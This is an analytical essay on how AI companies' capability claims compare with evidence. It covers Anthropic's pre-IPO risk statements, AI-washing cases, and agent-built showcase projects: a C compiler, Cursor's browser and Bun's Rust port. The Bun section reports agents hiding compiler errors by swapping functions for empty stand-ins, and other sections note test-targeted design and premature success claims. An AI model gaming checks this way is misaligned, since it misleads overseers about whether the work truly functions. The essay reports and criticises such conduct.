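On October 26 Anthropic told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2 it said that it "may imminently meet" it. On November 9 it said in a safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

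Acting on expectations makes sense as a safety policy. Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits to see the trend in the data will strengthen its safeguards too late. But investors can read the same sentence as a sign that the business plan is working. Outsiders can't check the claim, because Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects, and its redactions prevented METR from publishing the forecasts.

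Liability explains this change more simply than advertising does. Once Anthropic had made its determination, leaving "may imminently meet" in the document could have misled buyers and exposed the company to lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which would be odd if the company wanted to advertise the change. On November 2, Anthropic also added to the document an unflattering admission that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

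### AI washing

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about AI made to investors or customers. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC brought cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Saniger had told investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on any online shop without human involvement, apart from rare exceptions, and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

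Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's January 2025 order, Presto at first failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the units it had installed. Presto later introduced its own version and claimed it eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people had to help with the great majority of orders. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances among its reasons.

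The Federal Trade Commission polices claims made to customers. In 2024 it took action against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

All three cases involved a specific claim that investigators could compare with the company's own records. In two of them, the company had hidden human labour, which could also happen in agent demonstrations. But a showcase project that produces a working compiler is nothing like the Nate case. Such a project is more likely to mislead by accurately describing an unrepresentative success, and these cases do little to discourage that.

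### Warnings as advertising

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so powerful that they are dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Days after submitting its draft S-1, the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown.

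Critics have a plausible case that warnings about AI's dangers serve the companies that issue them. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also calling it powerful, and newspapers will repeat the claim for free. Outsiders can't easily test a model they can't use. Any rules that follow may hurt small rivals more than a company with a large legal department, and an offer to slow down if everybody else does doesn't commit the company to anything until they agree. The industry has also issued such warnings before. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

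Defenders of the companies reply that many people with no shares to sell give the same warnings, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that warnings put off customers and invite regulation. Anthropic's S-1 offers a test of part of this dispute. If warnings of danger helped sell shares, the company should have emphasized them in a document written for investors. It did warn investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported. But Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it barely covered risks to everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that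 Anthropic was also trying to loosen some safeguards on its strongest models because customers disliked how often the models refused requests.

So Anthropic apparently doesn't think investors and customers want alarm. This weakens the advertising theory without refuting it, since warnings might still attract recruits, journalists and officials. Motives can also be mixed. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, sees *When AI builds itself* as partly marketing but also as reflecting a lot of sincere belief. A warning can be good for business and still be correct, so the evidence for the danger matters more than the motive.

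Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview is specific enough to test. In April 2026 the company restricted the model, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which means working out how to use them to break in. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

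The review is evidence that the warning had substance. Exploitation turns a known bug into an attack, so a sudden improvement in it is a good reason to give defenders a head start. But the review also counts against the broadest version of the claim, because defenders most need to find flaws, and the evidence on finding them was weaker. A lead of seven months is substantial but temporary. If the trend held, other developers' models would reach the same level before the end of the year whether or not Anthropic released its own.

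Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months, which is long enough for the selected organisations to fix some of their worst vulnerabilities, but also about as long as a company might choose for an ordinary staged launch. The timing therefore doesn't help much to decide between the two explanations.

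## How showcase projects are built and announced: a C compiler and a web browser

Outsiders could hardly test Claude Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's web browser were much easier to check because both companies put the code online. The engineers behind both projects also explained their methods, so readers can work out who did what and how the claims changed before reaching the public.

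### Sixteen agents and a compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) how he got agents to write one for C, the main language of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). The compiler had to be written in Rust, use no outside libraries, be compatible with GCC (the standard free C compiler), support several kinds of processor and compile Linux. He specified some of the internal design and left the details to the agents.

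Sixteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 built the C compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 1,400 for each of the compiler's 100,000 lines. A line of code is usually about ten tokens, so roughly 99% of what the agents wrote was text other than the final code, such as reasoning, commands, notes and code they later replaced.

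A simple harness ran each agent in a loop inside its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and a new session began. No agent was in charge. New sessions had no memory of earlier ones, so agents had instructions to keep detailed notes. One agent accidentally ended its own loop with a command that killed the program running it.

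### Tests for a reader with no sense of time

The loop was useful only if the agents could tell whether they were making progress, and Carlini put most of his effort into that. He found good test suites for compilers, wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs, and watched what the agents got wrong so that he could add tests for it. Near the end of the project, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he added automatic checks on each change and stricter rules to keep out changes that broke working code.

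The test harness also had to work around Claude's limitations. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and thousands of lines of test output would have crowded out the task, so the harness printed a few lines and put the rest in a file that agents could search. Claude also can't tell the time and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so the harness had a fast mode that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same random sample, which let it see whether its changes had broken anything, but different agents got different samples, so together they covered all the tests.

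### How GCC divided up the Linux kernel

The agents used the tests to divide the work as well as to check it. When hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. After the compiler passed 99% of the suite, each agent worked on compiling a different small program, such as the database SQLite. This didn't work for Linux, because compiling it is one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

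The way out was to use GCC as an oracle:

1. The harness compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in the files that Claude's compiler handled.
3. If it doesn't work, the harness gives some of those files back to GCC and tries again, to narrow down the fault.

Each agent could now work on different bugs in different files. If one file in a batch of 1,000 is at fault, repeatedly halving the batch finds it in about ten attempts. Some files worked on their own and failed only in pairs. To find those pairs, the agents also needed delta debugging, which looks for the smallest combination that still fails.

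GCC is free, and programmers have been improving it since the 1980s. Anyone who can use it as an oracle already has a better C compiler than the one the agents made, so the project is useful mainly as a measurement, which is how Carlini presents it. The method has more practical value for ports such as Bun's. It has the least for a program unlike any that exists, because there is no oracle to supply the right answers.

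### What came out

The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three families of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and can compile and run the game Doom, a traditional test among programmers. Carlini listed its faults himself:

- On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for this stage, against a limit of 32, so it hands the stage to GCC. Carlini calls this cheating. The other two families of processor don't need it.
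- The agents had only begun on an assembler and a linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, and both were still buggy. The demonstration video used GCC's.
- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.
- It fails on some projects and can't simply replace a real compiler.
- The Rust code is reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

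He tried hard to fix several of these but only partly succeeded, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that worked. The list is therefore a fair guide to the limits of that model in that harness in February 2026. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

He also reported that older Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. This suggests that the task was at the edge of what Opus 4.6 could do, but it doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 would succeed if it started again.

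The agents worked on those test suites until they passed, so the 99% pass rate is limited evidence of how well the compiler handles other code. Held-out tests, which the agents never saw, would have been better evidence. The large programs are a partial substitute, though the agents had worked directly on some of them, including the databases SQLite and Redis. Carlini invited readers to try the compiler on their own C projects, which is a kind of held-out test.

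Lattner (2026) reviewed the code later that month in *The Claude C Compiler*. He created LLVM and Clang, the main free alternatives to GCC, and he could read the full history of changes because Anthropic had published it. He called the result a competent textbook implementation, like something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He also thought it was a milestone for the industry, because the agents had kept a large system coherent and not just written isolated functions. But several design choices seemed to him meant to pass the tests, where a person would have looked for a general solution. He concluded that the compiler wouldn't work well on programs outside its test suite, and thought its public bug reports confirmed this.

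Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access while it worked. Programmers normally use that term when the people writing a program haven't seen the original's code. Lattner says the code of GCC and LLVM is clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. He doesn't object, having learned from GCC himself when he built Clang, but he saw nothing novel in the result. Claude's exposure to that code limits how far the result generalizes, because a model trained on several C compilers will write another more easily than an equally complex program that nobody has written.

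### "Without active human intervention"

Carlini wrote at the start of his post that agent teams work "without active human intervention". That is accurate if "active" means sitting with the agents to answer questions or approve each step, which nobody did. But he changed the tests when agents went wrong, added the checking system when they broke working code, and devised the GCC method when they got stuck. These were interventions in the broader sense that a person helped, corrected or redirected the agents during the work, and without the GCC method the agents might never have compiled Linux.

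InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quoted an X user who pointed out that a human engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and find workarounds. The article's summary nevertheless dropped the word "active" and described the agents as running without human intervention. Some enthusiasts compared the agents' two weeks of work with GCC's 37 years of development. Steve Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that GCC fully worked for the C language of 1987, and that the decades since had been spent supporting new versions of the language and new hardware and improving optimization.

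Carlini wrote the post mainly to advise engineers on designing tests and harnesses, so after the opening he describes his own work openly, but he doesn't say how many hours it took. If a researcher costs an employer $500,000 a year, two weeks of full-time work would cost about $19,000, nearly as much as the tokens. Carlini also thanks eight colleagues by name. A customer repeating the project would need $20,000 for tokens and someone able to do his part.

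### A browser with thousands of agents

A browser engine reads the code that describes a web page and works out what to draw on the screen. Writing one is so hard that almost every browser in use relies on one of three engines. On January 14, 2026, Lin announced in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents at Cursor had been building a browser engine from scratch, called FastRender.

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, had begun the browser as a side project in November. *Towards self-driving codebases*, his longer account from the following month, describes several failed designs. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and kept declaring success too early. Agents of equal rank, coordinating through a shared file, got in each other's way so badly that 20 did the work of one to three. They also avoided the hard parts. In the final design, planner agents split the goal into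 tasks, and worker agents carried them out without talking to one another.

The agents had several sources of feedback. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, lists the official specifications of the web's languages, screenshots to compare against a correct version of a page, and the Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of faulty code. Lin chose a browser partly because browsers are well specified and anyone can see how well one is working. At its peak, the project ran about 2,000 agents at once. It used trillions of tokens in all, at least several hundred times as many as the C compiler project, but the announcement gave no cost.

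### From the repository to the headline

The claim grew stronger at each step. When Cursor announced the project, the public repository contained a lot of code that didn't compile. Lin wrote in the announcement that the agents had run for nearly a week and produced more than a million lines of code, and he included a recording of the browser. He reported "meaningful progress" but didn't say that the browser worked or explain how to run it.

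Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, then wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". A Hacker News forum user, nindalf, quoted Truell as saying it had more than 3 million lines of code, a "from-scratch" rendering engine and a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. Willison later put the code at about 1.6 million lines. The two figures may count different files, but a reader who saw only Truell's would have overestimated the amount of code, which was already a poor measure of success.

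The headline of The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* said the swarm "delivers a working browser". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, published in Fortune on January 23, that Truell's message had drawn more than 6 million views. The article's headline said the agents had built and run a browser for a week "with no human help". A hurried reader could easily think the browser had run for a week, but it was the agents that had.

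The article itself was more careful. Goldman called such systems buggy, incomplete and expensive, and quoted a Cursor engineer who wouldn't yet delete Chrome. Apart from Cursor's staff, though, the main interviewee was an engineer at OpenAI, whose model the agents had used. Goldman also quoted Willison's surprise at how capable the browser was, but left out the failed builds, which had been public for a week and which Willison had mentioned in the same post.

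### The outside check

*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that a pseudonymous programmer tried to compile the code two days after the announcement and got 34 errors. Cursor's own automatic checks were also failing, but recent changes had been added anyway. The programmer then checked the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not marked any version as known to work, so nobody could reproduce the recording. The programmer accepted that Cursor had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked, but objected that it had implied this.

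This was good evidence that the published code was broken, but weaker evidence that the browser had never worked, which embedding-shapes also suspected. By Lin's figures, the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, so 100 commits could represent as little as six minutes of work, and the project had nearly 30,000 commits. Lin later explained that so many agents compiled their code at once that the disks became a bottleneck, contrary to embedding-shapes's guess that they never tried to compile it.

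Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied on Hacker News that the harness sometimes left the code incomplete, as it had at the time of the post, and that he had now added a newer version that fixed the builds. Other users asked what he had done after the complaints and who had made certain commits. Cursor later said that the agents made the vast majority of the commits, so humans may have made some.

The errors were a deliberate trade-off. When the harness required perfect code before every commit, one small mistake could hold up all the agents, many of which would try to fix it at once. Lin therefore allowed a small, steady rate of errors and relied on other agents to repair them soon afterwards. He added that such a system may need a separate clean version, which an agent tidies up before release. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but Cursor published the experiment without the clean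 version. A single working copy with build instructions would have answered most of the criticism.

### What "from scratch" meant

The repository's list of outside libraries included parts of Servo, an experimental browser that Mozilla started, and QuickJS, a JavaScript engine. nindalf concluded that the browser was just a more complicated way of using Servo. Another user in wilsonzlin's thread replied that nindalf hadn't checked how the code used those libraries, and that the agents had written most of the layout system and the JavaScript engine. Lin made a similar defence, but agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts themselves.

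Truell's message named six parts of the browser. Their origins, as far as the Hacker News discussion and Lin's interview with Willison establish them, were mixed:

| Part | Written by the agents | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| HTML parsing | Some | Servo's code for splitting HTML into its elements |
| CSS cascade (which style rules apply) | Most | Servo's code for matching rules to elements |
| Layout | Most methods | Taffy, a library for two common methods, which the agents modified |
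| Text shaping | The surrounding text system | HarfBuzz, a standard library |
| Painting | The painting system | Skia, a standard graphics library |
| JavaScript engine | An unfinished engine, switched off | QuickJS, as a stopgap |

It was therefore an overstatement to say the browser was built "from scratch", but it was also wrong to call it "just Servo". wilsonzlin proposed that a from-scratch browser might fairly use any library that other major browsers use. HarfBuzz and Skia pass that test. Taffy was harder to defend, and he was already removing it. One participant wondered whether an investor could sue Cursor over the phrase "from scratch" if Cursor's valuation fell. Such an investor would struggle to meet the standard of proof under Rule 10b-5, the securities fraud rule.

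The agents chose nearly all the libraries. One agent added QuickJS because other agents hadn't finished the JavaScript engine it needed. Lin blamed his instructions, which didn't specify which libraries were off limits. A later run with an explicit list corrected the problem.

That later run helps explain what "no human help" meant. According to the interview, nobody can steer the system once it has started, only stop it. The week-long run was therefore free of human intervention in a stricter sense than the compiler project was. But the research consisted of several runs, and in Lin's summary, "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans". He rewrote the instructions as he saw what went wrong. Early instructions to implement the specifications led agents to work in depth on obscure features that few websites use. The first version also had a basic design that couldn't be developed into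 a full browser.

### The repaired version

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post that takes its title from Cursor's, Willison (2026) describes testing the repaired code on January 19. The new build instructions worked, and a browser window opened on his Mac. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a misplaced quotation mark appeared several times. He thought the results were very impressive, and took the mistakes as a sign that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing engine, which would have drawn the pages correctly.

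Earlier that month Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he now thought he might have been off by three years. FastRender was still far from a full browser. When Lin demonstrated it a few days later, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow to appear, and JavaScript, which many modern websites need to do much at all, was off because the agents had disabled their unfinished engine. Truell's "kind of works" was a fair description of this version, but the public couldn't get this version when he wrote that.

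### One agent and 20,000 lines

Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser too, directing a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, for three days to produce 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Willison opened his blog in it and found everything in the right place except for one missing picture. He also found the code fairly readable. He had expected such a project to need millions of lines and an elaborate harness.

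FastRender had about 80 times as much code as the small browser but wasn't clearly better on the pages Willison tried. The comparison is a little unfair to Cursor, which was attempting much more, including a JavaScript engine that the small browser didn't have. Cursor was also testing whether thousands of agents could work together without a person, whereas an experienced engineer steered the small project throughout. But a reader who took a million lines as a sign of how much the agents had achieved was badly misled, because extra code can come from agents writing the same thing several times as well as from extra features.

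Lin (2026) conceded in July, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, that the browser "fell far short of polished software". In its next experiment, Cursor had an old and a new version of its harness try to rebuild SQLite in Rust from SQLite's documentation. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model doing the coding, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. With xAI's Grok 4.5 instead, the old harness made 68,000 commits in under two hours, about 70 times the new one's pace. It also produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes, and Cursor had to pause it.

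The evidence was much better this time. Lin scored the results on held-out tests that the agents weren't told about, checked the code for cheating, and published scores and costs for the failures as well as the successes. After four hours the new harness had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. Outsiders still can't use the code that Cursor released to check the published scores, because it came from a run with Opus 4.8 working alone, which Lin had graded only informally. SQLite's source code is also public, so a model may have been trained on it even if the agents couldn't look at it during the test.

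Cursor had a commercial reason to continue this work after the browser. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that fleets of agents have moved from a research project to Cursor's core product. The browser advertised a way of working that the company would soon sell. The browser's critics were right to ask for better evidence, though they would have been wrong to conclude that agents couldn't build a browser.

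By November 2026, one person without a team could have a more useful browser. Rašić (2026), an independent developer, describes in *AI is building me a web browser* how Claude wrote a browser over seven weeks that Rašić now uses for ordinary reading. It has about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests. It runs JavaScript with its own engine but struggles with complex web applications. Rašić used spare capacity on a $100-a-month subscription and estimates that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at list price.

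Rašić also started with many agents in parallel. They edited the same files, used up tokens very quickly and spent much of their time resolving conflicts, so after a few days he allowed only one task at a time. The project has gone smoothly since. He chose which websites should work and left every technical decision to Claude, which used Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, as its reference for correct behaviour. On the BBC's page, all 2,745 elements are within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Rašić doesn't know Rust and has never looked at the code, so his account is good evidence that the browser works for him but provides little evidence about whether it is safe or well built.

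## The port of Bun from Zig to Rust: a showcase that went into production

People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and several companies run their products on it, whereas few people would notice if Claude's C compiler or Cursor's browser stopped working. Anthropic's agents rewrote Bun from Zig into Rust in May 2026. By December, people had been using the Rust version for more than five months, so the port has a record in use that most showcase projects lack.

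### One company in three roles

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, for example on a server. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles code for websites. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 and wrote the first version alone in a year. His company had raised $26 million but had no revenue when Anthropic bought it in December 2025, according to *9 posts tagged “bun”* (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic already depended on Bun. Claude Code reaches millions of users as a Bun executable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code’s $1B ARR*, and Anthropic presented its purchase of Bun as a way to speed up Claude Code. Anthropic therefore owned Bun, sold the model that rewrote it and employed the man who described the port, which is a good reason to look for outside evidence. But Anthropic also took a risk that Cursor didn't take with its browser.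 If the new Bun had crashed often, Claude Code would have crashed with it, and paying customers would have noticed.

### Why Sumner wanted Rust

Bun had too many crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) traces many of them to how the program managed memory. A program has to free each piece of memory, releasing it for reuse, exactly once and only after it has finished using it. Failing to free memory causes a leak, while freeing it twice or using it after it has been freed may cause a crash or a security vulnerability.

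Bun constantly passes data between JavaScript, which frees memory automatically, and Zig, where the programmer has to write the clean-up everywhere it is needed. Rust can free memory automatically once the data is no longer needed, and its compiler normally rejects code that uses memory after it has been freed.

Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take a small team a year and stop all other work, so he had planned to enforce a stricter coding style in Zig. Then he decided to spend a week testing whether an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could do the rewrite.

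### From the porting guide to passing tests

Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept Bun's structure, so that his team would still recognize the code. Tidying could wait. He ran the work through about 50 "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code, which are loops in which one agent does a task, others review it and another applies the corrections. It went like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit, and listed the answers in a second file.
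2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They started on all 1,448 Zig files. Within two minutes, agents sharing one copy of the code were disrupting each other's work with version-control commands. Sumner had the instructions changed to ban those commands and spread 64 agents over four copies. At their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet.
4. They fixed compiler errors. The Zig code had been one large unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 smaller ones that would compile faster. Untangling them revealed about 16,000 errors. Some agents made errors disappear by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify.
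5. They got the program to start, then to run a single test, and finally to run the whole test suite on six combinations of operating system and processor. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

At least two reviewing agents checked each change. They saw the change but not its author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, an agent's code asked a system library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the memory after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake. The writing and reviewing agents were all Claude, so they may share blind spots. Sumner's team later found 19 new bugs that both had missed.

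### What $165,000 paid for

Bun's Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Translating it took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list price, or roughly $0.31 per line. By July the Rust version had about 780,000 lines, which brings the cost to $0.21 per line of Rust, almost the same as for the C compiler. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Anthropic itself paid less than list price.

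The $165,000 covers only the work before Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code. It leaves out his time, the 14 weeks between the merge and the first stable release, and the test suite, which the team had built up before the port began.

The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. Bun runs them as programs, so they work the same way whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, making nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Had the tests been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and a mistake in a translated test could have hidden a mistake in the program. Sumner reports that the agents skipped or deleted no tests, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running, which was sensible because the agents had already "fixed" functions by emptying them.

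Willison quotes the software developer Paul Dix, who thinks people underrate the port when they say it was easy because the agents had the old program to compare against. In Dix's view, AI can produce very complex software for anybody who can build a verification system and give proper direction. He may be right, but then the verification system is the difficult part. Gergely's conditions for repeating the port include an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and many companies with old programs to modernize have neither.

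Sumner directed the agents, and for most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and read their output. When he found a problem, he usually changed the instructions and let the agents redo the work rather than correcting the code by hand. He read the file on data lifetimes and compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig. He can't have read all of it, since reading a line every two seconds, day and night, for 11 days would cover only about 475,000 lines. Still, he describes the method as one engineer "closely monitoring" the agents, which is a more modest claim for them than the publicity for the compiler and the browser made.

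### The successive accounts

| 2026 | Announcement | State of the port |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | 99.8% of tests pass, but a "very high chance" of throwing the code away | An experiment |
| May 14 | Sumner merges the port | The main version of Bun's code, but not a release |
| July 8 | Full account, with costs, mistakes and a disclosure of who owns Bun | In Claude Code since June 17, and available to others as a test version |
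| August 20 | Release notes for Bun 1.4 | The stable version |

*Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, published by devtake, reports early statements that agents had written 960,000 lines in six days and that Sumner might discard them all. He merged the code within days. The sudden change looks suspicious, but his July explanation is plausible. He said he hadn't expected the experiment to work and changed his mind as the tests began to pass. If the 99.8% pass rate referred to individual tests, only about 120 were still failing. His caution may have been sincere, but it left other people very little time to object to a decision he had described as unlikely.

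A participant in the Hacker News thread *I work on Bun and this is my branch* suggested that Anthropic might have secretly done the rewrite earlier and staged the six-day version as a marketing stunt. Nobody in the thread offered evidence. The history of more than 6,500 commits, with its false starts and repairs, makes a secret earlier rewrite unlikely, though it can't show whether Anthropic had rehearsed on other programs.

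Sumner had been promising a full account since May 9, so the post took him much longer than the port. Gergely met him shortly before it appeared and found him unwilling to say much, because US export controls had temporarily taken Fable out of use. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, suspects that the team used the delay to improve the program so that it would compare better with the old version. Both explanations for the delay could be true. Sumner opens the post by disclosing that Anthropic owns Bun and employs its team, and that he used a pre-release model for much of the work. Customers therefore could not have repeated the project with the same model in May, even if they had known the method.

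The opening summary of the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), lists new features and speed improvements and mentions the port in its last sentence. Willison (2026) remarked that the notes downplayed it. The team may have thought that users care more about features, or it may have been tired of the argument. Nobody was hiding the port, since the short description attached to the same page puts it first.

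The reduction in Bun's file size also turned out to be smaller than first reported. Sumner's July post said that the program file had shrunk by about 20% on Linux and Windows, partly because of the port, but its figures came from a test version. In the August stable release, the reduction for ordinary PC processors was 13% on Linux and 10% on Windows, and the Mac versions were slightly larger than before.

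### Andrew Kelley's objections

Kelley is an expert critic with a stake in the argument. Bun was perhaps the best-known program written in his language, and Sumner's company gave the Zig Software Foundation $60,000 a year, payments that stopped after the sale to Anthropic. The Zig project also bans contributions written by AI. *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) is openly hostile to Sumner and spends much of its length on his conduct as a manager, which has no bearing on whether the port works. But Kelley also writes that he was glad Bun left Zig, because he thought its code was poor and reflected badly on the language. He also concedes the main point, writing that he hadn't believed the technology could manage such a port but that "he did it", meaning Sumner.

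Kelley mainly argues that engineers get rid of bugs by spending time on them. Sumner presented a choice between a strict style guide and a language that enforces the rules, and Kelley thinks this leaves out the option of slowing down and fixing things. Sumner partly agrees, since he says other Zig users don't have Bun's bugs, and he attributes the difference to Bun's unusual mix of automatic and manual memory management.

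The best evidence that the language mattered is a memory leak in Bun's bundler. The Zig version leaked about 3 MB per build and reached 6,745 MB after 2,000 consecutive builds, while the Rust version reached 609 MB. Sumner says the team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but never felt confident enough to merge a fix, because Zig had no equivalent of Rust's automatic clean-up. That is his account of his own team's failure, but the leak is easy to test because he published the code.

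Kelley also asks why anyone should trust a test suite to check a million lines of new code when the same suite had missed so many bugs in the old code. A port uses the suite mainly to show that the new program behaves like the old one, and the suite can do that reasonably well even if both programs contain the same undetected leak. But he is right that passing the suite doesn't show that the port added no bugs. By July the team knew of 19 bugs that the port had added, and said it had fixed them all.

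Most of these came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an assertion (a check in the code) always runs the code inside it. The Rust version that the agents chose is removed from the finished program, along with any code inside it. As a result, a feature that updates web pages during development broke in some cases, though it still worked in the debug version. Elsewhere, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects hit.

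Sumner reported that Bun was 2% to 5% faster after the port and credited link-time optimization, which improves the whole program when its parts are joined. Kelley replied that Zig had always supported this and that Bun had probably ignored advice to switch it on. Neither account fits the record well. According to daily.dev's *Bun v1.3.14*, the last Bun release written in Zig already used the technique across Zig and C++. *Cross-builds, SIMD rewrites, and major hardening land* (2026), an automatic summary of changes to Bun in late May, describes it as "back on Linux" after the port. If both versions in Sumner's comparison used it, it can't by itself explain the difference in speed.

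Kelley has a stronger case on the size of the program. By Sumner's own figures, the port itself accounted for 6.8 MB of the 18 MB reduction on Linux and 3.8 MB of the 18 MB reduction on Windows. The rest came from later work, much of which the team could probably have done in Zig. Sumner also says the port's saving was largely due to Bun's earlier overuse of a Zig feature that runs code during compilation. Kelley says he had warned Bun about that for years.

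Sumner and Kelley contradict each other about fuzzing, which means feeding a program strange inputs to find crashes. Sumner writes that Bun's team was fuzzing the old version around the clock, but Kelley writes that the team told him on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. They may have been talking about different periods, and readers have little reason to trust one man's memory over the other's.

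Kelley's last complaint is that Sumner left out compilation speed. The Zig compiler, which is about as large as the old Bun, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds after a small change. Sumner's post gives no such figures for the Rust version. The old Bun may not have compiled that fast either, because it used its own modified version of Zig. In May, after another Hacker News user recommended the faster Zig 0.16, Sumner, posting as Jarred, said Bun's version was based on 0.15.1. So the old Bun might have reached speeds like Kelley's with a newer compiler, but it is still fair to ask how quickly Bun compiles now.

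*The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* is a reply to Kelley (2026) by a blogger who openly favors the port. It praises the guide, the trial run and the reviews, and stresses that Sumner didn't just type one prompt and wait. It defends Sumner's method well, but Kelley mostly objects to what the July post credits to Rust.

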